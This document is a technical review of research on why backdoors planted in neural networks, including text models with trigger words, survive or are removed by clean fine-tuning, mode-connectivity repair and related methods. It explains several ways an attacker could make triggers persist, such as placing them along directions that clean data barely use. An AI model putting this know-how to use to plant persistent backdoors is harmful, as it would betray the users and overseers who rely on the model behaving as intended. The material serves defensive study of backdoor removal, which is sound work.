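Training looks for the control point that makes the average loss along the curve as low as possible. Each step draws a random t, builds the network φ(t) and computes its loss on a batch of data. If g is the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights of φ(t), the chain rule gives the update

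c_new = c − η × 2t(1 − t) × g

Using this method, which keeps the endpoints fixed, Garipov and colleagues found curves of nearly constant training loss and test error for several image classifier architectures. These paths are not unique. When they trained a path of two straight segments twice between the same endpoints, the corners of the two paths were 29.6 apart, compared with 50 between the endpoints.

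Networks on such a path all have low loss, but their predictions differ. Garipov and colleagues combined the predictions of the network at one end with those of a network 40% of the way along. This pair performed as well as the two end networks combined, and combining networks helps only if they make different mistakes. So there is no reason to expect all the networks on a path to give the same prediction for a triggered input.

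Most of the evidence for mode connectivity comes from image classifiers, and some of it is weaker than it looks. *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) notes that two large networks in the 2018 experiments came from the same pretrained network, which makes them easier to join. In *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026) found low-loss paths between independently trained image generators and between small models that match pictures with captions. They had to move a few layers at a time and retrain after every move. None of these networks had a backdoor.

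### A flat valley in two dimensions

A network with two weights is enough to see how a backdoor can disappear along a flat path that fine-tuning never takes. Let its output be

q(px + s)

where p and q are the weights, x is an ordinary feature, and s is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. Suppose the correct output is x. On clean inputs the network outputs pqx, so any pair of weights with pq = 1 is perfect. The trigger adds q to the output. Say the attacker needs it to add at least 1.5. Then p = 0.5 and q = 2 make a backdoored network, while p = 2 and q = 0.5 make a repaired one.

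Halfway along the straight line between the two models, both weights are 1.25. Their product is 1.56, and the squared error for x = 1 is 0.32. On a Bezier curve with its control point at p = q = 0.75, the error never rises above 0.0003. At t = 0.25 on that curve, q is 1.44, so the backdoor has already stopped working.

Fine-tuning on clean data does not follow this curve. At p = 0.5 and q = 2, the clean loss and its gradient are both zero, so the weights do not move. If the new clean data require slightly larger outputs, so that the best product is 1.1, p starts to move four times as fast as q, because the gradient for p is proportional to q and the gradient for q is proportional to p. Gradient descent with small steps moves the weights across the valley to its new floor, near p = 0.547 and q = 2.012, with almost no movement along it. The clean loss is zero again, and the trigger has slightly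 more effect than before.

### Joining two backdoored networks

*Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2020) used Bezier curves to repair real networks. The experiments used two common network designs, VGG and ResNet, and two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The researchers put a white block in the bottom-right corner of 10% of the training images and gave those images the attacker's label. They trained two networks on this data, then trained a curve between the two on 50 to 2,500 clean images.

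For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, attack success was 99.9% at one end of the curve and 98% at the other. It fell to almost nothing by t = 0.1 and stayed there for most of the way to t = 0.9. At t = 0.1 the weights are still 0.81w₁ + 0.18c + 0.01w₂, so they come mostly from a backdoored network. With 2,500 clean images, clean accuracy there was 88%, compared with 85% and 87% at the ends. Away from the ends, the networks classified triggered images correctly about as reliably as clean ones, so they had stopped reacting to the trigger.

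Fine-tuning one of the backdoored networks on the same clean images gave more mixed results:

| Data and network | Clean images | Path: clean accuracy | Path: attack success | Fine-tuning: clean accuracy | Fine-tuning: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 2,500 | 88 | 1.1 | 84 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 250 | 77 | 3.3 | 74 | 1.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 2,500 | 87 | 0.6 | 85 | 0.7 |
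| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 250 | 77 | 2.3 | 83 | 20 |
| SVHN, VGG | 2,500 | 95 | 2 | 93 | 11 |
| SVHN, VGG | 250 | 87 | 9 | 89 | 30 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 2,500 | 96 | 2.5 | 96 | 14 |
| SVHN, ResNet | 250 | 89 | 4.3 | 89 | 63 |

All figures are percentages. The clearest case is the last row, where both repairs reached 89% clean accuracy but fine-tuning left a backdoor that worked 63% of the time. For the VGG network on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning had already removed the backdoor, and the main benefit of the path was higher clean accuracy. With only 50 clean images, that benefit grew to 17 percentage points (63% against 46%). For the ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 images, the path removed more of the backdoor than fine-tuning did, but its clean accuracy was 6 points lower.

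Zhao and colleagues reported results at different points on the curve for different networks (t = 0.1, 0.2 or 0.7). An owner who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success, so they couldn't use it to choose the point. This probably matters little here, since most of the curve was free of the backdoor.

They also tried pruning filters that had little effect on accuracy and then retraining. Attack success was still between 37% and 94%, higher than after fine-tuning alone in all 20 combinations of data, network and number of clean images. This is further evidence that pruning before fine-tuning does not generally help.

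### Random changes to the weights

Zhao and colleagues tested whether any large change to the weights would break a backdoor by adding random noise to the backdoored networks. The noise on each weight had a standard deviation equal to the difference between the path's two ends at that weight, so it typically moved a network about as far as the distance between them. For the VGG networks on CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell to 21% and 24%, while attack success stayed at 97% and 91%. A larger test with 1,000 noisy copies of one network gave similar results, and they concluded that random changes are unlikely to produce a good repair.

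That conclusion seems right, but the numbers do not show that the trigger still worked in the noisy networks. A broken network that gave the attacker's label to every image would have a clean accuracy of about 10% and an attack success rate of 100%. The noisy ResNets on CIFAR-10 came close to this, with clean accuracies of 12% and 10% and attack success rates of 95% and 97%. The neuron noise in *BAN* later had a similar effect.

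The distances are not comparable either. On a curve with little bend, the network at t = 0.1 is about a tenth of the way to the other end, and the noise moved networks roughly ten times as far. The experiment shows that most directions lead to bad networks at the larger distance, but it provides little evidence about small random changes.

### No barrier, but no slope

For these networks and this kind of trigger, the curves connect the backdoored weights to weights without the backdoor, and the clean loss stays low along the way. A barrier of high clean loss therefore can't explain why the backdoor survives. But the curves are also nearly flat, so the clean loss has almost no gradient along them to move the weights away from the backdoor.

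In a second experiment, Zhao and colleagues showed that the same two networks can be the ends of one curve that is backdoored throughout and another that is mostly clean. They imagined an attacker who knows about the repair and trains a whole curve, including its two ends, on poisoned data. The attack failed less than 5% of the time anywhere on this curve. The attacker then releases only the two ends. When Zhao and colleagues trained a new curve between these ends on clean images, most of the networks between t = 0.25 and t = 0.75 had lost the backdoor.

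The starting point probably explains much of why training a curve on clean data removes the backdoor, while fine-tuning often fails to. Fine-tuning starts at the backdoored weights, where the clean loss is already low and gradients are small. If the curve's control point starts halfway between two independently trained networks, the networks in the middle of the curve initially perform very badly at everything. Training on clean data then has to rebuild their normal behaviour, but nothing in that data rebuilds the response to the trigger. This explanation would also fit a later finding in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that the method often fails when the owner has only one backdoored network and joins it to a fine-tuned copy of itself.

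The clean gradients may also help explain why results differed between datasets. Before any repair, the VGG networks misclassified 13% to 15% of clean images on CIFAR-10, while the ResNets misclassified only 5% to 8% on SVHN. Fine-tuning had more errors to correct on CIFAR-10, where it removed the backdoor. This explanation is only plausible, because the comparison covers just a few networks.

Zhao and colleagues offered a different account, based on input gradients. An input gradient measures how the loss changes when the pixels of an image change while the weights stay fixed. For an image x close to another image x₀, a first-order approximation gives

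ℓ(x) ≈ ℓ(x₀) + ∇ₓℓ(x₀) · (x − x₀)

If two networks have the same loss at x₀ and similar input gradients there, they should respond similarly to images near x₀. Zhao and colleagues compared each network on the curve with the two ends, using the distance

m = (1 − s)/2

where s is the cosine of the angle between two input gradients. The distance is 0 when the gradients point the same way and 0.5 when they are at right angles. Taking the nearer of the two ends each time, they found smaller distances for clean images than for triggered ones. They inferred that networks on the curve keep the ends' behaviour on clean images and lose it on triggered images.

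This is a useful description of the repaired networks, but it doesn't explain why training on clean images should change the input gradients of triggered images. The argument also requires the loss at x₀ to stay constant along the curve. That assumption is reasonable for clean images, but the loss on triggered images with the attacker's label must rise sharply as the backdoor disappears.

### Straight lines and shared features

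Fine-tuning produces a network related to the original, whereas Zhao and colleagues' main experiment used independently trained networks. Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, found that networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay close together and in the same basin, a region where loss does not rise along the straight line between them. Networks trained from separate random weights do not share a basin. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, asked what this implies about the features a network uses.

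The experiments used planted cues instead of backdoors. In one dataset, CIFAR-10 images contained a 3 × 3 pixel box whose position depended on the class, so a network could read the label from the box and ignore the object. In another, the colour and position of a box together encoded the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. In the third, called Dominoes, each CIFAR-10 image was joined to a picture of a type of clothing that corresponded to the image's class.

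A cue differs from a backdoor trigger in that every class has its own cue and the training labels are correct. But a test image can show the object of one class with the cue of another, and the share of such images that the network assigns to the cue's class is roughly analogous to attack success rate.

Lubana and colleagues count two networks as mechanistically similar if the same changes to the input leave their losses unaffected. Moving the box, for example, ruins the predictions of a network that relies on it and makes no difference to one that looks at the object. They then asked whether a straight line joins the two without a barrier, which means that for every t between 0 and 1

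L((1 − t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≤ (1 − t)L(θ₁) + tL(θ₂).

Lubana and colleagues easily found a low-loss Bezier curve between a network trained with cues and one trained without them, but they found no low-loss straight line, even after reordering the neurons of one network to match the other. They also derived from earlier theory that, if networks have enough spare weights, a continuous low-loss path must connect even those that use entirely different features.

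The same pattern appears in language models. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, studied models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Some relied on shortcuts such as shared words, and others generalised better. Loss rose along the straight line between models of different kinds, but curves of nearly constant loss between them were easy to find.

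Lubana and colleagues conjecture from their results that if no low-loss straight line joins two networks, even after allowing for symmetries such as the order of neurons, the networks use different features. To conclude that fine-tuning keeps a backdoor because the network stays in the same basin, we would need the converse, that networks joined by such a line use the same features. Lubana and colleagues say explicitly that the converse can fail. In a linear model, for instance, every point on the straight line between two exact solutions is also an exact solution, whatever features each of the two uses. The conjecture alone therefore does not establish this explanation of why backdoors survive fine-tuning, which rests on their experiments.

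### What fine-tuning does to a planted cue

Lubana and colleagues trained networks on images with cues, then fine-tuned them for 100 passes on images without them. With a small or medium learning rate, a straight line of low loss still connected the fine-tuned network to the original, and the network still relied on the cues. With a large learning rate, a loss barrier appeared on the line and the network stopped using the cues. But a large learning rate also destroys useful features and makes fine-tuning much like training from scratch, which is a drawback when clean data are scarce.

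Small learning rates did work in one case, when every training image had contained a cue. That network had learned nothing about the objects, so it failed on images without cues and fine-tuning had to teach it new features. This supports the idea that fine-tuning pushes the weights to change only when the clean loss is high. It also fits Wu and colleagues' suspicion that fine-tuning works better on networks that still make many mistakes on clean images.

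A more practical test used only 2,500 clean images. When 60% of the original CIFAR-10 training images had contained cues, a network fine-tuned at a medium learning rate still followed the cue over the object 83.4% of the time. That figure fell to 46.6% when 90% of the training images had contained cues, perhaps because those networks had more left to learn about the objects. The other two datasets showed no such steady trend. At a small learning rate, the CIFAR-10 figure stayed near 90% regardless of how many training images had contained cues.

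In one comparison, they froze all layers except the last, replaced the last layer with random weights and trained it on clean images alone. If the cue had activated only neurons that are silent on clean images, the new layer could not have learned which class each cue stood for, and the network would have followed the cue about 10% of the time. It followed the cue 57.1% of the time, so the cue must have activated many of the same neurons as real objects of the matching class. Backdoors with false labels may behave differently, because the network sees the trigger on objects from the wrong classes.

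### Forcing the network out of its basin

If fine-tuning keeps old features because it stays in the same basin, a repair could push the network out deliberately. Lubana and colleagues built such a method, connectivity-based fine-tuning. Let θ_C be the original weights, which rely on the cue, and θ the weights in training. The method minimises

clean loss + B + I/K

where K is the number of classes. The barrier term is

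B = average over t of |1 − L_cue((1 − t)θ + tθ_C)|

where L_cue is the loss on images with cues, and the values of t cluster around 0.5. This term is smallest when networks about halfway between θ and θ_C have a loss of 1 on those images, which corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 37%. It therefore creates a barrier on the straight line back to the original network. The invariance term is

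I = Σₖ ‖mean features of class k with cues − mean features of class k without cues‖²

where the features are the outputs of the second-to-last layer. It makes the network represent a class in the same way whether or not the cue is present.

The method largely broke the networks' reliance on cues when 60% of the training images had contained them:

| Data | Repair | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with random cue | Follows cue over object |
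|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7 | 23.6 | 83.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fine-tuning, small rate | 75.8 | 17.5 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Connectivity-based | 74.1 | 73.4 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning, medium rate | 44.4 | 12.8 | 85.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Fine-tuning, small rate | 43.1 | 10.3 | 93.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Connectivity-based | 42.7 | 36.4 | 14.6 |
| Dominoes | Fine-tuning, medium rate | 77.4 | 43.8 | 56.1 |
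| Dominoes | Fine-tuning, small rate | 76.4 | 37.5 | 62.4 |
| Dominoes | Connectivity-based | 72.0 | 67.5 | 9.9 |

The results are averages over three training runs. On CIFAR-10, the fine-tuned networks classified about 76% of plain images correctly, so testing them on clean data would not have shown an owner that a misplaced box could cut this to 24% or less. The method was less successful on CIFAR-100 when 90% of the training images had contained cues. The resulting network followed the cue 46.0% of the time, compared with 57.9% after fine-tuning at the medium rate and 30.9% at the small rate.

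Lubana and colleagues also removed each added term in turn, and the results only partly support the idea that leaving the basin is what stops a network from relying on the cue. In CIFAR-100 networks trained with 70% cues, the barrier term was essential. Without it, the network followed the cue 88.9% of the time, compared with 21.2% under the full method. On CIFAR-10, the network followed the cue 78.6% of the time after ordinary fine-tuning at the medium rate, 18.6% without the barrier term, and 8.6% under the full method, so the invariance term alone accounted for most of the reduction.

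The barrier term alone has a different weakness, because it pushes the network away from its old features without specifying which new ones to use. On Dominoes, again with 70% cues, a network trained without the invariance term correctly classified 74.6% of images without a cue but only 28.2% of those with the correct cue. It had learned to avoid the class that the cue indicated, so the cue still influenced its answers.

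Both added terms need images that contain the cue, so the method is unsuitable for removing an unknown backdoor. An owner who had triggered examples could label them correctly and train on them directly.

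## Input directions that clean data barely use (2020–2026)

Low-loss paths show that the clean loss can stay flat between a backdoored network and a repaired one, but they don't explain why. One explanation is that training on clean inputs can change a network's weights only along directions that occur in those inputs. If the trigger lies in a direction that clean data never use, the network's response to it can stay as the attacker left it. Kurita and colleagues relied on this for rare words in 2020. The same mathematics applies to images and, in a weaker form, to directions that clean data barely use.

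### Why weights along an unused direction stay fixed

Take one neuron in the first layer, with weight vector w and input x. For a single example, the chain rule gives

gradient of w = g × x

where g is a number that depends on the example and on the rest of the network. One step of gradient descent on n examples is therefore

w_new = w − (η/n)(g₁x₁ + g₂x₂ + … + gₙxₙ).

However many steps fine-tuning takes, the total change in w is a sum of multiples of clean inputs. Now let u be a vector of length 1 at right angles to every clean input, so that u · xⱼ = 0 for all of them. Multiplying both sides by u gives

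u · w_new = u · w.

If the trigger, with strength s, adds su to the input, it adds s(u · w) to the neuron's weighted sum, and fine-tuning leaves that amount unchanged.

This holds even if the neuron is active on every clean input and fine-tuning changes all of its weights, as long as the changes cancel along u. The same algebra applies to later layers, with the outputs of the previous layer in place of x, so a backdoor can also survive in neurons that clean inputs use. Suppose two neurons always have equal outputs on clean data, and the next layer multiplies those outputs by weights p and q. Every clean example gives both weights the same gradient, so both may change, but p − q does not. If the trigger raises the first output by 1 and lowers the second by 1, it adds the same amount, p − q, to the next layer's sum before and after fine-tuning.

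This protection is weaker in deeper layers because fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, and the two neurons may then stop having equal outputs. Changes in later layers can also alter the trigger's effect. In the two-weight network q(px + s) from the previous section, clean data never contain the trigger's input s, but they can change q, which is the trigger's effect on the output.

Convolutional networks are a harder case. A first-layer filter is applied to small windows at every position in the image. A filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in three colours has only 27 weights. The windows in photographs are so varied that probably none of the 27 directions is completely unused, though clean data may vary very little in some of them.

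The argument can also fail with Adam, a common alternative to plain gradient descent that scales the step for each weight separately. Suppose every clean input is a multiple of (1, 2), so the direction (2, −1) is unused. Plain gradient descent moves the two weights along (1, 2), which doesn't affect the response to (2, −1). Adam's first step moves both weights by about the same amount, along (1, 1), which does affect it. Adam leaves a weight unchanged only when its input coordinate is zero in all clean data.

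### Trigger words missing from the fine-tuning text

Text models provide exactly that case. A text model stores a vector of numbers for each word in its vocabulary, called the word's embedding, as one row of a large table. Looking up a word is the same as multiplying the table by an input that has a 1 at that word's position and 0 everywhere else. Every word therefore has an input coordinate of its own, and the gradient of its row is a sum over the places where the word occurs. If the trigger word never occurs in the fine-tuning text, its row gets a gradient of exactly zero. (Some language models use the same table to score possible next words. In those models, every row gets a gradient from every prediction.)

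*Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings* (2021) shows that an attacker can plant a backdoor by changing only the trigger word's embedding, a single row of the embedding matrix.

But an unchanged row doesn't guarantee a working backdoor. Kurita and colleagues varied the fine-tuning settings for their film-review classifier. At a learning rate of 0.00002, attack success stayed at 100%. At 0.00005, it fell to 65.0%, and clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 90.1%. If letter strings such as "cf" hardly occur in film reviews, their rows barely change at either rate, so changes in other layers probably explain the drop in attack success. Weight decay had no effect on attack success, but the test was weak because, with a decay setting of 0.00001, the plain formula shrinks a weight by only one part in five billion at each step.

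*Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (2021) adds that standard fine-tuning of pre-trained models changes only the weights in the top layers, and that users can easily erase backdoors planted by earlier methods. Both findings fit the idea that the later layers are the fragile part of a word-triggered backdoor. They also suggest that a backdoor in a lower layer could survive for a different reason, since that layer may barely change even when clean text uses all of its input directions.

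### Images that fill only part of their space

For images, the corresponding assumption is that clean data lie in a subspace, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full input space. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies a network with one hidden layer, where only the weights into that layer are trained. It shows that training on such data leaves these weights at their random starting values along directions perpendicular to the subspace.

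As a result, even a network without a backdoor responds to directions it has never seen. Let d be the number of input dimensions, ℓ the number that the data don't use, m the number of neurons and k the number active on some input. Melamed and colleagues prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16), the output's gradient along the unused directions has a length of at least

√(kℓ / 2md).

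If half the neurons are active and the data leave half the dimensions unused, a small movement in the right unused direction changes the output by about 0.35 times the movement's length. An ordinary colour photograph is a vector dozens of units long, so a movement that is small by comparison can still change the predicted label. Researchers have also shown that one such direction works for many inputs at once, much like a backdoor trigger, even though nobody planted it. Responses that survive in unused directions are therefore not specific to backdoors.

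An attacker can use these directions. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (2021) considers linear classifiers whose clean data lie in a subspace. If the trigger points outside it, some linear function is zero on every clean input but not on the trigger. Adding a multiple of that function to a classifier installs a backdoor without changing the output on any clean input. *Demystifying Poisoning Backdoor Attacks from a Statistical Perspective* (Wang, Kundu and colleagues, 2023) reaches a similar conclusion for a broader class of models. When clean data lie in a subspace, a trigger of any size can work.

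Real images only approximately satisfy this assumption. Melamed and colleagues measured how many directions account for most of the variance in two standard datasets. In CIFAR-10, where each photograph consists of 3,072 numbers, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance and 216 for 95%. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, the figures are 86 and 153. Most directions are therefore nearly but not completely unused, so the exact argument doesn't apply to them.

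### How fast a nearly unused direction loses its weight

A linear model shows what happens when clean data vary slightly along the trigger direction. Let the output be w · x, and let the loss on one example be half the squared error, ½(w · x − y)². Write V for the variance of clean data along u. Suppose the data have mean zero, and that variation along u is unrelated to the label and to variation in other directions. The average gradient along u is then V(u · w), so each step gives

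(u · w)_new = (1 − ηV)(u · w).

The weight along the trigger direction shrinks by the same factor at every step. It halves after ln 2 / −ln(1 − ηV) steps, or about 0.69/(ηV) when ηV is small. Weight decay with strength λ changes the factor to 1 − η(V + λ). With a learning rate of 0.01 and the usual decay of 0.0005, the half-lives are:

| Variance along the trigger | Steps to halve, no decay | Steps to halve, with decay |
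|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 69 |
| 0.01 | 6,930 | 6,600 |
| 0.0001 | 693,000 | 115,500 |
| 0 | never | 138,600 |

In this model, whether a backdoor survives depends on how long fine-tuning lasts. A few thousand steps remove the backdoor if the variance along the trigger direction is 1, but barely weaken it if the variance is 0.0001. When the variance is below the weight decay strength, here 0.0005, weight decay removes the backdoor faster than the clean data do.

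Raising the learning rate helps only to a limited extent, because gradient descent on this loss becomes unstable once η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance in any direction. If that variance is 1, even the largest stable learning rate leaves a half-life of about 3,500 steps at V = 0.0001.

A real trigger usually combines several directions, and each part fades at its own rate. If half of a trigger's effect comes from a direction with variance 1 and half from one with variance 0.0001, after 500 steps without weight decay the first part has almost vanished and the second retains 99.95% of its strength. Attack success could therefore fall quickly at first and hardly at all afterwards. Whether it falls at all depends on how much effect the attack needs. A trigger that starts with four times the effect it needs keeps working for two half-lives.

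Classifiers normally use cross-entropy instead of squared error, which slows the decay further. For two classes, an example's pull towards a smaller weight is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network gives to the right label. If p is 99%, this factor is about 0.01, so a half-life of 69 steps becomes about 7,000.

The assumption that variation along u is unrelated to the label matters too. If clean inputs with a larger component along u tend to belong to the attacker's class, fine-tuning moves the weight towards a positive value instead of zero.

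### A theorem that fine-tuning removes backdoors

For the bowl-shaped, strongly convex losses described earlier, Li and colleagues also worked out how many steps clean fine-tuning needs to remove a backdoor. Let α be the poisoned share of the training data, and let σ_b and σ_p be the minimum curvatures of the clean and backdoor losses. Let γ_p be a limit on how quickly the gradient of the backdoor loss can change. Their theorem starts from the minimum of the mixed loss and uses a learning rate of 1/(σ_b t) at step t. The weights then come within a distance ε of the clean minimum after

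αγ_p / (ε(ασ_p + (1 − α)σ_b))

steps.

In the linear model, the curvature along a direction equals the variance of the data along it, so σ_b is at most the smallest variance along any direction. If the clean data don't vary along some direction, σ_b is zero and the theorem doesn't apply. If the smallest variance is 0.0001, the theorem applies but requires a learning rate that starts at 10,000 and falls to 0.01 only at the millionth step.

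Weight decay adds λ to the curvature in every direction, so the theorem now guarantees that even a backdoor in an unused direction eventually disappears. With the half-life of 138,600 steps, however, an ordinary fine-tuning run would remove little of it.

Li and colleagues also tested real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They poisoned 10% of the initial training data with a patch, a faint overlaid image or a slight warping of the picture. Then they updated each network 15 times on clean data, each time rotating the digits another 4 degrees or shifting the colours of the photographs a little further. Attack success fell gradually for all three triggers on both datasets, while clean accuracy stayed level.

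Weight decay alone probably doesn't explain why the backdoors weakened. The updates used a learning rate of 0.01, a decay of 0.0005 and momentum of 0.9. Over a long run, that momentum makes each step about ten times as effective. If the CIFAR-10 updates used batches of 512 images, as the initial training did, they took about 3,700 steps in total. In the linear model, an unused direction would still have about 83% of its weight by then. Either clean data used the trigger directions to some extent, or changes elsewhere in the network weakened the backdoors.

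Some of their other results fit the decay formula. More visible triggers survived longer, as expected if a trigger with a larger effect takes more half-lives to fade. Higher learning rates shortened survival, and at a constant rate of 0.5, every backdoor worked at most half the time after one update. That rate also reduced clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 60%. A schedule that rose to 0.5 and then fell back to zero removed the backdoors just as quickly but kept accuracy at 91%. Five passes through the data on such a schedule add up to more total movement (learning rate times number of steps) than all 15 ordinary updates combined.

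The formula fits the effect of longer training less well. Under the formula, taking four times as many steps should have the same effect as making the learning rate four times as high. But when Li and colleagues increased each update from 5 passes to 20, backdoors survived for only slightly less time. They suggest that the weights may have been stuck in a local minimum. A higher learning rate apparently does more than speed up a steady decay, which agrees with Lubana and colleagues' finding that only large learning rates moved networks out of their basin.

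The theorem allows for more steps when the poisoned share of the training data is larger, but in the experiments backdoors survived for less time once that share passed a certain level.

### Trigger features inside trained networks

For deeper layers, the question is whether a trigger produces features that clean images lack. Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025), in *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, measured something close to this in classifiers of CIFAR-10 photographs. They compared a layer's outputs on triggered images from other classes with its outputs on clean images of the attacker's target class. Their measure is the average cosine of the angle between the two sets of outputs, with negative values counted as zero. It mainly covers the features that matter for recognising the target class. A value of 1 means the outputs point in the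 same direction, and 0 means no overlap.

| Trigger | 13th layer: triggered vs target | 13th layer: target vs itself | Last layer: triggered vs target | Last layer: no trigger vs target | Last layer: target vs itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Faint chessboard | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Single pixel | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Faint patch | 0.22 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.52 |
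| Patch, correct labels in training | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.77 |
| Slight warping | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Different trigger for each image | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| Altered colour depth | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

"Last layer" is the last convolutional layer, and "target vs itself" compares clean images of the target class with one another.

For the first six triggers, triggered images are no closer to the target class in the last layer than the same kinds of images without a trigger. The network still assigns them to that class, so it must respond to something other than the class's usual features. Yang and colleagues show how this can happen in a linear classifier. Training on poisoned data makes the target class's weight vector a sum of clean examples of the class plus a multiple of a triggered example. Part of that triggered example lies outside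 the span of the clean ones.

Overlap with the target class generally falls in deeper layers, but Yang and colleagues name the last two triggers as exceptions. The overlap more than doubles for triggers that differ from image to image and for triggers that alter the colour depth. Warping is a partial exception, because its overlap rises from 0.40 in the fifth layer to 0.53 in the thirteenth before dropping to 0.33.

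Ordinary fine-tuning removed the backdoors with these three triggers in Xu, Liu and colleagues' comparison with neuron noise, while those with a patch or an overlaid image survived. The explanation predicts this, since training on clean data should change the response to features that clean images share. But the two studies trained their networks separately, and Yang and colleagues used a slightly different network design for these three triggers. The different design may partly explain why the triggers' overlaps in the thirteenth layer are so high, since clean images of the target class also overlap more with one another in those networks.

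A low overlap with one class doesn't mean that clean data leave the direction unused, because images from the other nine classes may vary along it. The original object in a triggered photograph also affects the measured angle. A better test of the explanation would plant triggers along directions in which clean data vary by different amounts, fine-tune each network in the same way and compare how long the backdoors last.

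### A backdoor with almost no effect on clean accuracy

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, solved a small model of poisoning exactly. It has two classes of data, centred at μ and −μ, with the same bell-shaped spread around each centre. The matrix Σ describes that spread. The attacker adds a trigger αv to a fraction π of one class and gives those examples the other class's label, where v has length 1 and α is the trigger's strength. The network is a single quadratic neuron:

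f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c

The sign of f gives the predicted class, and u is now the direction of the neuron's quadratic feature. A trigger is hidden if it has no overlap with the difference between the classes once each direction is measured in units of its spread. For a hidden trigger, the best u points along the trigger, measured in the same units. Training on clean data alone gives β = 0, but poisoned data make β negative, and the squared term then acts as a detector that pushes triggered inputs into the attacker's class.

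Clean accuracy changes only in proportion to the square of the poisoned share π, so halving π cuts the change to about a quarter. The weights change in proportion to π, but to first order in π this makes one class slightly easier to classify and the other harder by the same amount, so the two effects cancel in the average.

The squared term also lets an attacker poison fewer examples without having to strengthen the trigger as much. An attacker who poisons 100 times fewer examples needs a trigger 10 times as strong in a purely linear model, but only about 3.2 times as strong with the squared term.

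How strong it must be also depends on its direction, through the quantity

T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v).

The necessary strength is proportional to 1/T. By Seddik and Seddik's formula, T = 1/√V if the data have variance V along v and v is one of the main axes of their spread. T is then 1 when V = 1 and 100 when V = 0.0001, so the trigger can be 100 times weaker in the direction that clean data barely use. Seddik and Seddik state the opposite, that T is large when clean data already vary a lot along the trigger. Their experiments placed the trigger along the direction of greatest variance, where, by the same formula, an attacker needs the strongest trigger.

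Independent results support the formula. Wang and colleagues found that the best trigger direction is the one in which the density of clean data falls off fastest. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved that the most damaging direction for linear models with squared loss is the one with the smallest variance. Attacks also worked best along low-variance directions in an 18-layer network trained on two classes of CIFAR-10. Flynn and colleagues also argue that triggers usually overlap little with the difference between the classes, because two random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost always nearly perpendicular. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine of the angle between two random directions is typically about 0.02.

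All three papers study how backdoors form, not what later fine-tuning does to them, so any conclusion about survival is an inference. The inference is straightforward for a linear model, where a low variance V along the trigger makes the backdoor easy to plant. It also keeps the factor 1 − ηV close to 1, so the backdoor fades slowly.

How long the quadratic detector lasts depends on how the network scales its feature. Seddik and Seddik scale u so that u · x has variance 1 on clean data. If fine-tuning keeps u fixed and trains the other weights with a learning rate of 0.01, β halves about every 200 steps. If u instead has length 1 and the data have variance 0.0001 along it, β takes about 14 billion steps to halve. The two scalings can give the same outputs on every input, but gradient descent shrinks β at very different speeds. Low variance along the trigger is therefore not enough to predict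 how long a backdoor lasts in a network that learns its own features.

### Triggers that are also natural features

The explanation assumes that a trigger is something clean data lack. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, argue that nobody can distinguish triggers from natural features without further assumptions about the data. They pasted hats onto some of the cat pictures in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. The trained network then tended to classify other pictures containing a hat as cats. Hats occur naturally in photographs, and a network trained on a collection in which many cats happened to wear them would learn the same rule without an attacker.

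A trigger doesn't require altered training data. Adding a small tennis ball to a picture of something else can make a network trained on the unmodified ImageNet classify the picture as a tennis ball. Khaddaj and colleagues cite a similar finding for CIFAR-10, where deer antlers make a network more likely to predict "deer". These responses should survive clean fine-tuning because correctly labelled tennis balls keep teaching the network to respond to that input direction. This is the opposite of the reason given so far, which is that clean data barely use the trigger's direction.

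Attackers can imitate such features. Yang and colleagues built a trigger from random pieces of a dog's face, with "dog" as the target class. At the strongest setting, the attack worked every time, and triggered images overlapped with clean dog images almost as much as clean dog images overlapped with each other (0.64 against 0.67). A backdoor can therefore exist without an unused direction. Fine-tuning on clean dog pictures would probably preserve this backdoor, since the network needs the same features to recognise dogs.

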